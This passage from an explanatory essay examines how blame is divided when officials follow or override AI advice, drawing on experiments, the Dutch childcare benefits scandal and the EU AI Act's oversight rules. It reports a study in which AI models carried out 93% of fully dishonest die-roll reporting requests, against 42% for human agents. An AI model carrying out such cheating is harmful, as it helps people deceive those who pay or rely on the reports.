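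Whether the AI advised or acted seems to explain most of the apparent conflict. People blamed the AI more than the user when it chose a harmful method and carried it out. They assigned most of the responsibility to the human when the human chose the method, carried it out, or made the final choice, as Leib and colleagues' decision makers did. The lending team falls between these cases because participants didn't know who had done what, and they split the responsibility fairly evenly.

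In Nyilasy and colleagues' final study, people assigned more responsibility to someone paired with an AI than to someone paired with a human, whether they were judging themselves or somebody else. Participants took 56 points of responsibility themselves when their colleague was an AI and 45 when the colleague was human. For Jo, a human in the same position, the figures were 64 and 55. People were easier on themselves than on Jo, but replacing the human colleague with an AI raised both shares by about 10 points.

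This means a distrustful official who says "the AI told me to" may win some sympathy but will still bear most of the blame. The official may also be blamed more than if two colleagues had jointly given the same bad advice.

### Letting the machine do the cheating

People who accept responsibility in an imaginary case may still avoid it when they stand to gain. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had participants report the results of ten die rolls that only they could see, and paid them more for higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine do it, and told it what to do in one of three ways:

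| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat with rules, a participant had to write something like "if I roll a 1, report a 6". With the dial, participants could get the same result without stating a lie, and Köbis and colleagues think this made cheating feel less wrong.

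*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found no clear evidence that participants writing instructions in ordinary language asked an AI to cheat more often than they asked a person. But human agents carried out 42% of fully dishonest requests, while machines carried out 93%. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the 93% figure may not hold for current ones. Even so, an office that replaces a junior official with software could lose someone who might have refused a dishonest request.

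The study measured cheating when people delegate, and did not test advice or blame. Its findings apply most directly to whoever configures an advisor. A director who turns a dial from "accuracy" towards "more closures" doesn't have to tell anybody to close clean restaurants. The officials then receive recommendations that look like neutral assessments, and the public will mostly blame the officials if they sign.

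This also helps to reconcile the die-roll results with the lending results. Participants in the lending studies were dividing responsibility for a mistake that had already happened, and they lost nothing by accepting some of it. Participants with the dial could make money, and nobody could check an individual roll. People may sincerely accept responsibility when asked afterwards and still choose arrangements beforehand that keep it vague.

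### Blame for following and blame for overriding

An official who distrusts an AI system can make two kinds of mistake: following it when it is wrong and overriding it when it is right. Suppose a wrong decision to follow brings an amount of blame *F*, a wrong decision to override brings *O*, and the official thinks the system is right with probability *p*. An official who cares only about avoiding blame will follow the system if

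(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *O*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *O*)

If following a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one bring the same blame, the official follows the system when it is more likely right than wrong. If overriding wrongly brings twice as much blame, the official follows when the chance that the system is right exceeds one third, so they will follow a system they expect to be right only 40% of the time. If following wrongly brings three times as much blame, that threshold rises to three quarters, and the official will override a system they think is right 70% of the time. Neither choice shows whether the official believes the system is more likely right than wrong.

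Evidence from American medicine suggests that doctors can face more legal risk for overriding AI advice than for following it. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it had recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI recommendations. Doctors may face different incentives in countries where court-appointed experts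 determine liability.

Albright's explanation for the bail decisions in Kentucky, that a recommendation shields judges from some of the blame, fits the same pattern. The incentive can also reverse. After a scandal about an algorithm, officials may override even good advice because they expect a public outcry if they trust an algorithm again. This could be another reason Dutch civil servants rarely followed the algorithm's score in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment.

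Knowing that others will examine a decision can also change how much weight people give an algorithm's advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked about 400 people to estimate the value of a house they imagined owning. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, and others had to report it on a loan application. Each then saw a valuation 6% below their own, from either an algorithm or an estate agent, and could revise their estimate. Some also learned that the advisor was highly but not perfectly accurate. The table shows the average weight of advice.

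| Advisor and purpose | No accuracy rate shown | Accuracy rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |

When people weren't given an accuracy rate, they put much more weight on the algorithm's advice if they had to report the value to a lender. This may be because an algorithm looks objective and is therefore easier to defend. In a follow-up with 101 people, 54% preferred the algorithm when their goal was an objective estimate, but only 37% did when their goal was an accurate one. It seems less likely that people simply wanted a cautious figure on the application. The algorithm's advice was always lower than their own estimate, but the estate agent's advice was just as low, and it received about the same weight whether or not they had to report the value to a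 lender.

The researchers had not predicted that people would rely on the algorithm more for the loan application, and the follow-up result was only marginally significant. People were also only slightly more concerned about having to justify the advice for the loan application (3.8 against 3.4 on a seven-point scale). Still, the experiment suggests that accountability doesn't necessarily make people more independent of an AI system. Somebody who doubts the system's accuracy may rely on it because it will be easy to defend later.

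When people saw the accuracy rate, they gave more weight to the estate agent's advice on the loan application but not to the algorithm's. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people under scrutiny pay more attention to an algorithm's remaining errors. However, the algorithm's advice already had a high weight, so there may have been little room for it to rise.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

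In the Netherlands, parents can claim a childcare allowance. During the 2010s, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay sums that ruined them financially. The government resigned in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The official reports describe at least three separate problems, though people often call the affair a case of a discriminatory algorithm.

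The algorithm helped select whom to check, but it didn't determine that a parent had committed fraud or calculate what they owed. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that a self-learning model gave applications a risk score and that staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the regulator found unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the staff who reviewed these applications received no explanation of the scores.

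Officials also started investigations without the model. In one case, they suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped its customers' allowances. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report on the case, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Not power play but fair play"), criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. Staff also used applicants' nationality when looking for organised fraud.

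The repayments were so large because of how officials and courts applied the law. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs could lose the entire allowance, so a parent with €500 in unproven costs might have to repay €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The parliamentary committee therefore criticised lawmakers, ministers and judges as well as the tax authority.

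Removing the algorithm would have changed who came under suspicion and ended one source of discrimination, but the childcare agency would still have been investigated and repayments would have been just as large. Without the all-or-nothing rule, the discrimination would have remained, but a false suspicion would have been far less ruinous.

Accountability was just as divided. The cabinet took political responsibility, the state paid compensation, and the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Public prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the authority. Parents who asked why they had lost their allowances sometimes received files with page after page blacked out, so even those who were compensated could be left without an explanation.

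### What Article 14 can and can't do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

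These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system that proposes restaurant closures probably isn't on the list, so the licensing office might never have to comply.

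Article 14 would have helped with part of the Dutch scandal, because staff can't interpret a risk score correctly if nobody tells them what it is based on. But the article wouldn't have changed the all-or-nothing rule, which some people had made and others enforced.

It also gives overseers the ability to override a system without changing the consequences they face for doing so. An official who expects twice as much blame for a wrong override as for wrongly following the system will often leave its output alone, even if the law permits an override. Appointing an overseer may then mainly create a moral crumple zone. An office could test whether its oversight works by occasionally inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the overseers catch. It could also judge overrides by the reasons officials had at the time rather than by how the case turned out.

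The rules mainly address the risk that people accept too much AI advice. When an official rejects the AI's proposal for a 180-day closure, they disregard its output, as Article 14 allows. Oversight then appears to work, even if the proposal still led the official to choose a longer closure than they otherwise would have.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. For most systems, however, the Act doesn't explicitly require the logs to show what the official did with each recommendation, so an office might record only the advice its staff accepted. Suppose the system proposes a 180-day closure in each of 1,000 cases, and officials reject every proposal but order 40 days on average instead of the 20 they would have ordered without the advice. The log of accepted advice would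 be empty, although the proposals had added 20,000 days of closures.

An auditor could use a log that included rejected proposals to check whether longer proposals were associated with longer closures. Establishing the cause would still require a randomised comparison with cases decided without the system.

Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. An official who rejected the proposal might tell the restaurant's owner, in good faith but wrongly, that the system had played no part. Only the office can make the comparison that would reveal the mistake, so it should be responsible for finding out how rejected proposals affect its decisions.
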